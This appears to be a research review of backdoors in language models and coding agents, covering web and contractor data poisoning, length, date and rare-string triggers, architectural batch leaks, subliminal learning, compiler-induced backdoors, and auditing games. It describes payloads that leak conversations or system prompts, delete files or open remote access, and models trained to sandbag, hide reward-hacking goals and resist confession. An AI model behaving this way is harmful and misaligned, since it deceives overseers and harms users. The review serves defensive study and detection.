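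Declarations worked far better than demonstrations, which reached only 3.2% for the path trigger and 0.0% for the rare string at the largest size. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a habit of replying, which later chat training overwrites, while declarations teach something more like a belief, which nothing in later training contradicts. Declarations are also harder to filter out because they look like ordinary technical writing.

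The backdoored agents looked normal enough in tests that a provider could release them with no reason for suspicion. On 300 ordinary command-line requests, they never produced the payload after any stage of post-training. On versions of the rare-string tasks without the trigger, the payload appeared in at most 0.06% of answers. Their scores on standard tests were also close to those of clean models. At 4 billion weights, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on five benchmarks of general ability after pretraining, against 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, the poisoned agents picked the right command 67.2% of the time and matched the whole reference answer 11.5% of the time, against 64.6% and 11.9% for the clean agent.

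### A fixed number or a fixed share

Poisoning 0.1% of 100 billion tokens took 100 million tokens, or roughly 500,000 documents of about 200 tokens each. Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts, including 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents. At that level, the 4-billion-weight agent still produced the payload for 1.4% of requests containing the rare string when given 32 attempts, and for 0.07% when given one attempt (Pass@1).

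The risk to a commercial model depends on whether an attacker needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the training text. NIST's guide gives an estimate of 11 trillion training tokens for one large model. At that size, a 0.1% share would be 11 billion tokens, or 55 million documents of this length, and even 0.0005% would be 275,000 documents. If the attacker needs only a fixed number, 2,500 documents might be enough, and one determined person could publish that many.

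Souly and colleagues' results point to a fixed number, at least for gibberish. Hu and colleagues' results for agents don't clearly support either view. These are their figures for declarations and the rare string:

| Model size (weights) | Training text (tokens) | Poisoned documents | Share of text | Pass@32 after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
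| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 4.0% (mean of three runs) |

The first three rows should look alike if only the number of documents matters, and the first row should be well ahead of the second if only the share matters. Neither view predicts the result for the 1.7-billion-weight model, which did better with 50,000 documents than it did on average with ten times as many and a higher share. All but the last row come from single training runs, and the three-run results show how much luck can matter.

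With only 250 documents, the backdoor failed completely in all five of Hu and colleagues' runs. Souly and colleagues' earlier attack succeeded with 250 documents, but those were much longer, totaling 420,000 tokens compared with about 50,000. That total is closer to that of the 2,500 documents that had a faint effect in Hu and colleagues' runs. The later task was also harder, because the model had to retain an exact command through three further stages of training. The number of documents needed may well be nearly constant for agents too, though higher, but nobody has done enough runs to show it.

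Both teams also made the attack easier by adding the poisoned documents directly to the training set. FineWeb's makers had filtered their web pages, but the poison went in afterwards, so neither experiment tested whether a provider's filters would catch it. Hu and colleagues cite 2026 work in which Graf and colleagues found that poisoned content can get through realistic web-crawling pipelines. An outsider also can't be sure which pages a company will collect, or when. The reported case of public text unlocking DeepSeek's model would be a real example of such poisoning if the text did act through training.

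These experiments also used smaller models than commercial providers typically do. The largest model in either study had 13 billion weights, and the largest agent had 4 billion. Some developers also add a stage between pretraining and post-training in which the model reads extra high-quality text, and its effect on a backdoor is unknown. Finally, the payload was one fixed string. Hu and colleagues did not show that poisoned web text could teach an agent anything more flexible, such as inserting a subtle security hole suited to the program it is editing.

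### Examples bought for post-training

Companies often get post-training data from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker might infiltrate such a contractor, though they add that researchers have studied the practicality of this less than that of poisoning the web.

They tested the effect of such an infiltration on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, by training it to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the backdoor worked, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered most. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could reach only through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. This is the only experiment here on a commercial hosted model. It shows that the model can learn a backdoor, but not that outsiders can put one into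 the version everyone uses, because fine-tuning produces a private copy for the customer. For models that write code, AISLE cites a 2025 study in which about 20 poisoned samples among 450,000 were enough.

A data supplier can plant a backdoor without including a suspicious word. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger. A language model has to track each token's position to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and this also gives it information about the text's length. The poisoned examples were ordinary passages long enough to act as the trigger, paired with the answer the attacker wanted.

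In a task of sorting news stories by topic, 90 poisoned examples produced an average attack success rate of 91.4%. To find out what the model was responding to, the researchers took short texts that should not have set off the backdoor and changed only the position numbers that the model received with the tokens. Adding the same amount to every number had no effect, but tripling the gaps between them made the model give the attacker's answer every time. The backdoor therefore responded to the distances between tokens, not to their wording.

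Wen and colleagues used the same method to make a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a business writes for its assistant. With the threshold set at 64 tokens, the model revealed the instructions 15% of the time at 60 tokens and every time at 67. The instructions in these tests had not appeared in the poisoned data, so the model had learned to copy out whatever instructions it currently had.

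The last experiment was closer to the imaginary support assistant that leaks its users' conversations. The researchers trained a model to add an email command to its reply once a conversation grew long enough, with the conversation as the body of the message. The user sets off the backdoor by continuing to talk, so no attacker has to be present. The model added the command in 1 of 100 trials when conversations were under 500 tokens, in 37% between 500 and 700 tokens, and in 75% above 700.

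The 75% comes from only 32 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 58% and 87%. The researchers counted a leak as correct if the first 30 tokens of the message matched the conversation, and they did not assume that a real product would send every email the model asked for. They call the experiment a proof of concept. The trigger is also more common than a trigger should usually be. Many everyday conversations are longer than 700 tokens, so a provider that tested a few of them with an email tool connected would probably see the strange commands. An attacker could avoid this by choosing a much greater length or by also requiring a particular word, and the team showed that a model can learn such a combined condition.

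Two further results suggest that a provider could weaken such a backdoor by accident without removing it. Real training data contains many long, innocent examples, which contradict the poisoned ones. Adding 100 of them reduced the success rate of the length-threshold backdoor only to 94.9%. Retraining the prompt-leaking model on an unrelated task reduced the leak to roughly 40%, and its accuracy on the new task was almost the same as a clean model's.

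Other abilities declined unevenly. In the model that the researchers describe in most detail, accuracy fell by less than a point at sorting news and by about 5.6 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A provider with a clean version for comparison might well investigate a drop as large as the one on MMLU.

### Models that somebody else has trained

A provider that sells access to another developer's model may choose a version that a third party has improved for a particular purpose, and that third party may have planted a backdoor in it.

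Minnich and colleagues warn about this route into coding agents, and three of them also helped measure it. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) modified two recent open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, so that a trigger in something the agent reads while working, such as a project file, makes it issue a harmful command. The surrounding software runs that command like any other. One payload deleted the user's working files, another leaked every command the user typed, and a third opened the machine to remote control.

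The researchers planted the backdoor with poisoned examples of coding work, each paired with a nearly identical clean example so that the model would learn to respond only to the trigger. They then used reinforcement learning on normal coding tasks to restore the abilities this had damaged. In tests after the poisoning stage, on five popular public code projects not used in training, the backdoored models carried out the payload in 84% to 95% of trials with the trigger and almost never without it.

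This took much more poisoned data than the pretraining results might suggest. The successful models were trained on one poisoned example for every two ordinary ones. That came to about 1,200 poisoned examples, a quarter of the training set once the clean counterparts are included. In tests of the command-leaking payload with one poisoned example for every ten ordinary ones, which would be about 240, the backdoor sometimes worked on tasks like those in training but never on the unfamiliar projects. A figure like "250 documents" for one kind of backdoor therefore can't be applied to another.

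The agents' written reasoning also revealed the backdoor to anyone who read it at the right moment. These models write out their reasoning before they act, and the poisoned examples included a passage in which the model noted the trigger and said it would carry out the payload. When the researchers left these passages out of the examples, the backdoor's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger. Syros and colleagues leave open the possibility that larger models could learn the behaviour without such passages.

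Their benchmark results are some evidence that a backdoor may affect a model's ability. The table gives average scores on two tests of coding agents.

| Model and test | Original | After poisoning | After the last repair step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9% | 38.1% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
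| Qwen3.5-9B, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3% | 47.4% | 47.3% |

The smaller model recovered and beat the original on one test, which would give people a reason to download it. Its attack success rate after the repair was 96.2%, slightly higher than before. The larger model remained seven points behind the original on SWE-bench Verified. Most of that gap came from tasks on which it ran out of time. Without those tasks, it scored 57.9% and the original scored 59.2%. A provider that compared the two would notice a change, but harmless retraining also commonly makes models slower.

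A backdoor planted in one setting does not always work in another. The researchers trained their backdoor on examples from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. When they ran the same two models in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, average success fell from 97% to 37% for the smaller model and from 91% to 63% for the larger. A provider that builds its own software around an adopted model might therefore have some protection by luck.

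The date can also serve as a trigger. *SilentCall* (2026) generated about 9,000 conversations about software work and made two versions of each. In one, the system clock gives a year before 2026 and the agent does only what the user asked. In the other, the year is 2026 and the agent also uploads data to an outside address. A model that learned this perfectly would show no sign of the backdoor in tests run in 2025, unless the testers set the clock forward to 2026.

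An attacker who holds the weights may not need to train the model to plant a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable agent model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a network. Advanced AI agents can spot these edits. Malware scanners for downloaded models would not catch any of these backdoors because they check only what happens when a model loads (*Model-as-a-Trojan*, 2026).

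### Code that mixes up customers' data

The remaining method changes the model's architecture, the sequence of calculations that uses the weights, without changing the weights themselves. It is also the only method described here that passes one customer's data directly to another customer.

Providers usually process requests from several customers together, in a batch, to make better use of expensive chips. Each customer's calculations are supposed to stay separate. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) showed that a few operations added to a model can break this separation. These operations check each request for a trigger and, when they find one, copy data from one customer's place in the batch to another's.

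An attacker who sends the trigger can receive the answer meant for a stranger in the same batch, or replace that answer with one of their own. Küchler and colleagues did not test this copying, because it works every time by construction. They tested a less predictable method, which shifts the model's internal state in a chosen direction while it answers the stranger. This could make a model repeat the stranger's question in its answer, where the attacker could read it. With the change inserted at the best place they found, three models with between 2 and 8 billion weights repeated 88%, 100% and 99% of 100 sample texts. The unmodified models repeated 5% to 8%.

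The attacker can't choose whose request lands in the same batch, so the method suits indiscriminate eavesdropping better than spying on a particular person. The attacker also has to get the altered architecture onto the provider's servers. Küchler and colleagues think that code review at the leading AI companies may deter a rogue employee from trying this. They see more danger in third parties who convert models to new formats or share modified versions, which smaller providers then download and run.

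Unlike a backdoor in the weights, this one can be checked for definitively. The team wrote a program that labels each customer's input and traces where the labels can travel through the model's calculations. If no label can reach another customer's output, this proves that the architecture keeps customers' data separate, at least for the input sizes the program examined. Checking even the most complex models took less than half an hour.

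Küchler and colleagues ran their checker on 1,680 publicly shared model files. It proved 361 of them safe, found that 269 let information pass between customers, and could not settle the rest. None of the 269 appears to have been an attack. They all used a standard method of storing numbers more compactly, which sets its scale from the largest and smallest values in the whole batch. One customer's input can therefore slightly alter the calculations for everyone else in the batch. The researchers think this leak may be difficult to exploit.

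## Experiments on backdoors that nobody planted

Like the accidental leaks that Küchler and colleagues found, hidden triggers can arise without an attacker. Ordinary training can produce them, but the clearest evidence comes from image classifiers, while most customers of hosted models use language models.

### Searching clean models

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of natural backdoors. It covered 56 downloaded models that had been trained in the usual way on clean data, of which 40 classified images, 14 classified text and 2 analysed computer programs.

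The team used 20 known backdoor attacks, with planted triggers ranging from small patches to colour filters, as a guide to what a natural trigger might look like. For each kind, they defined a trigger with adjustable settings, such as the shape and colours of a patch. They used the model's weights to calculate which adjustments would push the model towards a chosen wrong label on a few hundred sample pictures, and repeated this until the trigger worked. A penalty kept the trigger no larger than a planted one of the same kind. They then measured its attack success rate on a full test set.

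In one widely used image classifier, adding a patch about 22 pixels square to pictures 224 pixels square produced the chosen wrong label for 93.8% of 50,000 pictures. The paper shows this patch beside a planted one about 48 pixels square. In a model that judges film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the verdict on 90% of the test reviews.

The team found 315 natural backdoors in the 56 models, with at least one in every model. Three existing scanners found only 24, 53 and 65 in the same models. Those scanners were built to catch planted backdoors by looking for a small fixed patch, and every backdoor they found used such a patch. The new search also covered triggers that move around the picture, blend into it or change its colours.

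The total of 315 depends on how many kinds of trigger the researchers tried, and some kinds are hardly hidden. The "composite" trigger, for example, covers half the picture with half of another. It worked 99.95% of the time on 20 small-image classifiers, a result Tao and colleagues call unsurprising. Natural patches are better evidence, with an average success rate of 88.3% on the same classifiers.

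These backdoors seem to come mainly from the training data. The team built triggers that worked on three classifiers and tried them on five others with different designs but the same training set. Most still worked more than 70% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The models had probably learned the same misleading details from the same pictures. An outsider without a hosted model's weights might therefore find a trigger in a similar model and use it on the hosted one.

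A provider can remove some of these backdoors by retraining the model on pictures containing the triggers it has found. In one classifier, this cut the success rate of patches from 95.0% to 26.9% and lowered accuracy by about two points, but composite triggers still worked every time.

### Adversarial examples and reusable triggers

A sceptic could object that these are only adversarial examples, inputs crafted to fool a model. Someone with access to an image classifier's weights can usually make it misread a picture by adjusting the pixels, and people don't usually call that a backdoor.

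An attacker has to calculate an ordinary adversarial change separately for each picture, but the 22-pixel patch worked on tens of thousands of pictures that the researchers had not used to find it. Tao and colleagues make this reuse part of their definition. They also require that the model be accurate on normal inputs, that the trigger lead to the intended wrong answer, and that a person still see the original subject of the picture.

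The objection is harder to answer for universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a model on many pictures. Tao and colleagues reply that these perturbations are limited to faint pixel changes and have no chosen target label. Those limits make them a narrower category more than a different kind of thing, and some of the natural backdoors that Tao and colleagues found could reasonably be called universal adversarial perturbations too.

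*Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study of natural backdoors in models that read and write code, describes a natural trigger as a real feature of the training data that the model has learned as a shortcut, and an adversarial pattern as an artificial product of a search. Its examples only partly support this distinction. One trigger, a variable name made up of five words, made a model pass faulty code as sound. One of those words appeared nowhere in the dataset, and two others appeared in fewer than ten of its roughly 27,000 samples. Another trigger, "filename", appeared in 3.7% of samples in a different dataset. Using it as a variable name raised an insecure piece of code from sixth to second place in code search results.

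The difference between those two triggers matters more to a customer than the terminology. A programmer could type "filename" on any working day, but almost nobody would come up with the five-word name without running a search for it.

### Accidental triggers in language models

The evidence gets weaker as the models become more like those that providers sell. Chen, Sun and colleagues tested 44 combinations of model, task and target answer. In UniXcoder, a small model that the team had trained to spot faulty code, natural triggers changed the verdict 68% of the time on average. In StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, which generate text and have about a billion weights each, triggers that should have reversed a word in a code summary, such as "open" to "close", worked only 5.4% and 7.1% of the time. The team counts these as natural backdoors too, although they rarely work. Planted triggers in the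 paper's smaller classifiers worked nearly every time.

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about hosted assistants. Murray and colleagues argue that developers combine separate collections of post-training data, each meant to teach one behaviour, and that a model may learn to recognise a collection by its style. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The question's form had apparently triggered a habit of contradicting the user.

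The team built a search tool that needs only black-box access. It takes a description of an unwanted behaviour, such as refusing a harmless request, and has one model write prompts that combine features like formal language or a demand for a yes-or-no answer. Another model scores the replies, and the next round favours the features that led to the worst replies. When the tool searched for needless refusals in six commercial models, four of them needlessly refused all 75 of the resulting prompts. Claude Opus 4.5 did so for only 1%. These figures measure what a determined search can find, not how often a normal user would be refused.

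To separate reusable triggers from one-off failures, the researchers took the 45 best prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one 20 times and collected 100 replies to every version. A one-off failure should mostly disappear when the prompt is reworded, but for most behaviours the failure rate stayed in the tens of percent, only slightly lower than with the original wording.

The researchers could trace causes only in Tülu 3, an open model, because its developers have published its training data. About 250 training examples taught it to reject questions with false premises, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" It then also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, even though he did. When the researchers trained new versions without the 250 examples, or with similar questions that had true premises added, the false denials decreased, which confirmed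 the cause. In another test, they rewrote logic questions in the style of a data-extraction exercise from Tülu 3's training set. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%, while a model with different training data hardly changed.

These results show that released commercial models respond to accidental triggers, but the payloads are mostly a nuisance, and none leaks data or runs a harmful command. Outside testers have reported a more serious fault in DeepSeek-R1, which wrote less secure code when prompts contained certain political terms. Three of the six researchers on Murray and colleagues' paper worked at Anthropic, so a provider's own staff helped find and publish these faults in its models, though only after release.

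### Triggers that no training example contains

Reviewers of Tülu 3's data could in principle have noticed the questions about inventions. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a December 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues, describes backdoors that leave much less evidence in the data. In an inductive backdoor, the model infers both the trigger and the behaviour from its existing knowledge, and no fine-tuning example shows them together.

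The paper's abstract, which Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) reproduces, describes a model that researchers fine-tuned on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second *Terminator* film. When they told it that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in the first film, which is set in that year. The model had learned about both films in pretraining, and the fine-tuning only had to point it towards the character.

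Another of the paper's experiments used 90 questions and answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each was harmless and none identified him. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format, and about 3,000 ordinary examples did not. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reused this data with GPT-4.1. When asked to give its name in that format, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 11% of general questions that asked for the format. The researchers found nothing unusual when questions didn't ask for it. This backdoor is only half inductive, because the data contains the trigger but not the behaviour.

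Betley and colleagues designed both datasets deliberately, so their experiments don't show that such backdoors arise by accident. Dubiński and colleagues studied a more plausible accident, in which some bad data gets mixed in with good. Earlier work had found that a model trained only on insecure code starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects too. Mixing in harmless conversations seems to prevent this on ordinary questions, but the misbehavior can still appear when a prompt resembles the insecure code. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, less than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to general questions were misaligned. When the researchers asked for answers to the same questions as a Python string, which resembled the insecure examples, the rate rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and was 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

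Training on recipes produced a weaker version of this effect. GPT-4o was trained on a set of recipes in which a fifth, all for fish, contained a poisonous ingredient. It answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. To find this backdoor, a tester would have to guess that the trigger was related to fish.

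A remedy can also create a trigger. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the bad training examples that makes the behaviour look requested, so that the model doesn't adopt it in general. Anthropic has used the method to train its production models. Dubiński and colleagues applied it to the Hitler data, using an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In nine of ten training runs, the model almost never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, even in the special format. With the instruction, it did so nearly every time, compared with 31% before the remedy. In some runs, telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the claim. Training a model on answers it had written itself weakened such effects but did not reliably remove them. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) tests a replacement intended to leave fewer surprising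 triggers.

Checking training examples one at a time will miss some backdoors. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned examples which fail to create a backdoor on their own can create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example showed good behaviour in its own setting, but in a related setting where the same behaviour was wrong, the rate of misaligned answers about privacy rose from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%, depending on the model.

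### Traits that pass through generated data

Developers often train models on text written by other models. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that such text can pass on a trait it never mentions, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. Then they fine-tune a "student", a copy of the original model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it says cats more often than it did before fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues saw this in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and in an open model from the Qwen family.

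Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that the lists probably contain no meaningful clue for a reviewer to find, such as too many nines because cats are said to have nine lives. The instruction to love cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks, in a way that depends on accidental features of its weights. The student has the same accidental features, so learning to pick those numbers also pushes it towards loving cats. To a person, or to a model with different weights, the numbers have no connection to cats. Cloud and colleagues asked AI judges to identify the trait from the data, and the judges failed.

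Hadley and Gultepe tested this explanation by adding random noise to a model's weights before making the teacher and student from it. If meaningful associations carried the trait, the noise should have weakened the effect. Instead, the shift in preference became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model.

If this explanation is right, the effect should disappear when the teacher and student start from different weights. It mostly does, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the teacher's answers covered many subjects.

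Nief and colleagues normally trained students with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. It also depended on the system prompt. The table shows how often students of a Qwen teacher that favored wolves mentioned wolves when asked about animals. Each result uses the add-on size that worked best for that training prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%.

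| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| A ChatGPT prompt | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |
| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |

The behavior in the second row looks very much like a backdoor, though talking often about wolves would not be one in itself. The model talks about wolves almost every time it is given one harmless sentence about who made it, and rarely otherwise. A developer who tested it with a different system prompt would have missed this.

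Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a dependable channel. They saw none in Llama 3.1, for example, but Hadley and Gultepe found that students based on the 8-billion-weight version named the teacher's animal almost 100% of the time. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many number lists and tuned the training settings for each model, which may explain the difference. They used LoRA, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that training all the weights removes the effect. If that finding holds for larger models, the risk is greater for companies that adapt a model with LoRA than for developers that retrain all of its weights.

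Other studies have found the effect outside lists of numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students picked up a teacher's favourite animal from its faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, though the effect was strong for only two of five animals. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) passed on a trait through the scores that an AI judge gave to a student's answers, but detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model. Testing the student for the teacher's trait may not be enough, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can pick up related traits instead. Most of this work concerns harmless preferences, and it is not yet clear how easily dangerous behaviour would spread through ordinary prose.

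### Faults that compilation introduces

A model can also change after training. Before putting a model into service, engineers often run it through a compiler, a program that converts it into a faster form for a particular chip. The compiler merges and reorders calculations, which can change the results because computers round numbers. For example, if a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

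Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, measured these differences for three common compilers and three image classifiers. The differences were tiny and did not change the label of any of the 100 pictures tested on each classifier. The team then investigated whether an attacker could exploit them, and whether they already caused problems in models nobody had tampered with.

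For the attack, the researchers built a model with a precisely set threshold near its beginning. A picture with the trigger produces a value just below the threshold in the original model, but rounding pushes that value above it in the compiled one. They trained the later layers to turn this tiny difference into the attacker's chosen label. Before compilation, the trigger did no better than chance, and four backdoor detectors scored the models much like clean ones. After compilation with official, unmodified compilers, the trigger worked between 96.6% and 100% of the time across six image models. The attacker still had to plant this backdoor by preparing the model for it.

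The researchers took 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and compiled them without changing anything. They adjusted pictures until a model's two highest-scoring labels were almost tied, so that a rounding difference could change which label scored highest. When compilation changed the label, they replaced the least important pixels with random values for as long as the label changed at least 80% of the time. They called the remaining pixels a natural trigger, and found such triggers in 31 of the 100 models.

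This is much weaker evidence of a backdoor than the engineered attack. The triggers were large. In one example, the researchers could replace 25,373 pixels, about half of a standard 224-by-224 picture. They tested the triggers on random backgrounds, not on ordinary photographs. Compilation only switched the model between nearly tied labels, so an attacker would gain little from it. By contrast, Tao and colleagues' patches made models give a chosen label even to clear pictures.

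The engineered attack does show that a provider can't rely on testing a model before compilation. It would have to repeat its backdoor tests on the compiled version for each compiler and type of chip it uses, because the researchers also made a backdoor that worked 99.8% of the time with one combination of compiler and chip and no better than chance with five others. Customers and outside researchers always test the compiled version, since it is the only one they can access.

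## Trials of finding a planted backdoor

Nobody knew how many accidental triggers the models in those studies contained, so nobody could say what share a search had missed. To measure that share, researchers have to hide a behaviour in a model and have someone else look for it. Some of these trials use backdoors in the strict sense, while others use a hidden habit or loyalty with no single trigger. The searcher's task is much the same in both, to find something wrong without knowing what it is.

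### Human teams

In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and other teams investigate the model without knowing what the behaviour is. Anthropic held such a game in 2025. Its model had a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and the researchers trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. But the game included no harmless decoy models, so it couldn't measure how often the teams would have wrongly reported a hidden objective in one.

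In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic added decoys (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging is when a model conceals its abilities during a test. A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. This is a backdoor in reverse, because the password switches on the model's full ability. The other three models performed normally, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion.

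A "blue team" of similar size then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. It had the models' weights but could not train the models. It read transcripts and tried different prompts. It also used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to look for a pattern associated with deception in the models' internal activity. The blue team classified one model out of five correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. In a second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct answers. It classified two out of five correctly, slightly below the average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin for each model.

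The red team had trained its sandbaggers to copy a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked genuine. The probes correctly detected deception in one sandbagger, but the decoys' strange habits also triggered them. Training was the most useful method. Training on a single correct example restored every sandbagger's full performance, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. That ambiguity matters less to a provider that only wants to remove the behaviour.

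The game was too small to estimate a detection rate, with only two sandbaggers and one blue team. The red team knew it was playing against skilled searchers and designed its models to defeat them. In a practice game with simpler models, ordinary prompting and reading transcripts mostly worked, though the blue team missed one sandbagger.

### AI agents as auditors

Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat an investigation once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent to investigate 56 models they had built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, appear in many conversations. Others are closer to backdoors. One model gives only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when its input suggests that it is generating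 training data.

The researchers taught the model each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which made four versions of each behaviour.

The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the suspect model and, in most tests, use one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted a success if any of them was right. They repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

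| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Making the model continue raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the model's answer begins, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from a standard set of safety tests | 30.9% |
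| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote a wide range of inputs for the tool, which the agent rarely did on its own. The agent never used raw text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper.

The agent discovered the model's bias towards Anthropic's researchers by making the model write the user's messages. The invented users kept saying they worked at Anthropic, so the agent claimed to work at various AI companies and noticed that the model's responses differed. With this method, it found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. It rarely found the bias through chat alone, and none of the tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped.

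Those internal tools raised the success rate by nearly seven points on the easiest models and lowered it by three or four points on the models with stronger training against confession. Trying to make the models more honest did the most harm, because the models reported faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on false leads.

The hardest models had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confession. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points. The test was lenient in one respect, because all 56 models had something to find and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A more capable agent might do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that such agents may need less help using their tools well.

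### Scanning the weights

A scanner is a program that checks a model's files for a backdoor, which is a narrower task than an auditor's. Microsoft's scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to poison them.

The scanner gives the model the marker that normally comes before a user's message, but no message. The model generates one, often by repeating something from its training. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for how the model picks its words. Between 42% and 95% of these outputs contained the planted trigger, depending on the model and the kind of backdoor. The scanner searches the outputs for recurring strings with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA, and cuts those strings into short candidate triggers.

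It then puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and takes three measurements.

The first sign of a backdoor is in the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Normally, the words of a question draw on everything that precedes them. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw on one another, but the words after the trigger draw little on it. A grid plot of the attention then shows two separate triangles.

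The scanner also measures entropy, or how random the model's output is. Entropy is three bits when a model is choosing evenly among eight possible next words, and zero when it is certain of the next word. A normal model asked to describe first contact with aliens could begin in many ways. If a trigger makes a backdoored model give a fixed reply, the entropy falls almost to zero.

The last measurement is how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes when the candidate is present. The scanner scores each candidate with a weighted sum of the three measurements, then tests the ten most suspicious on further prompts. For backdoors with a fixed reply, it checks whether the answers to 24 unrelated questions become nearly identical. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it checks whether the candidate at least doubles the rate of security flaws.

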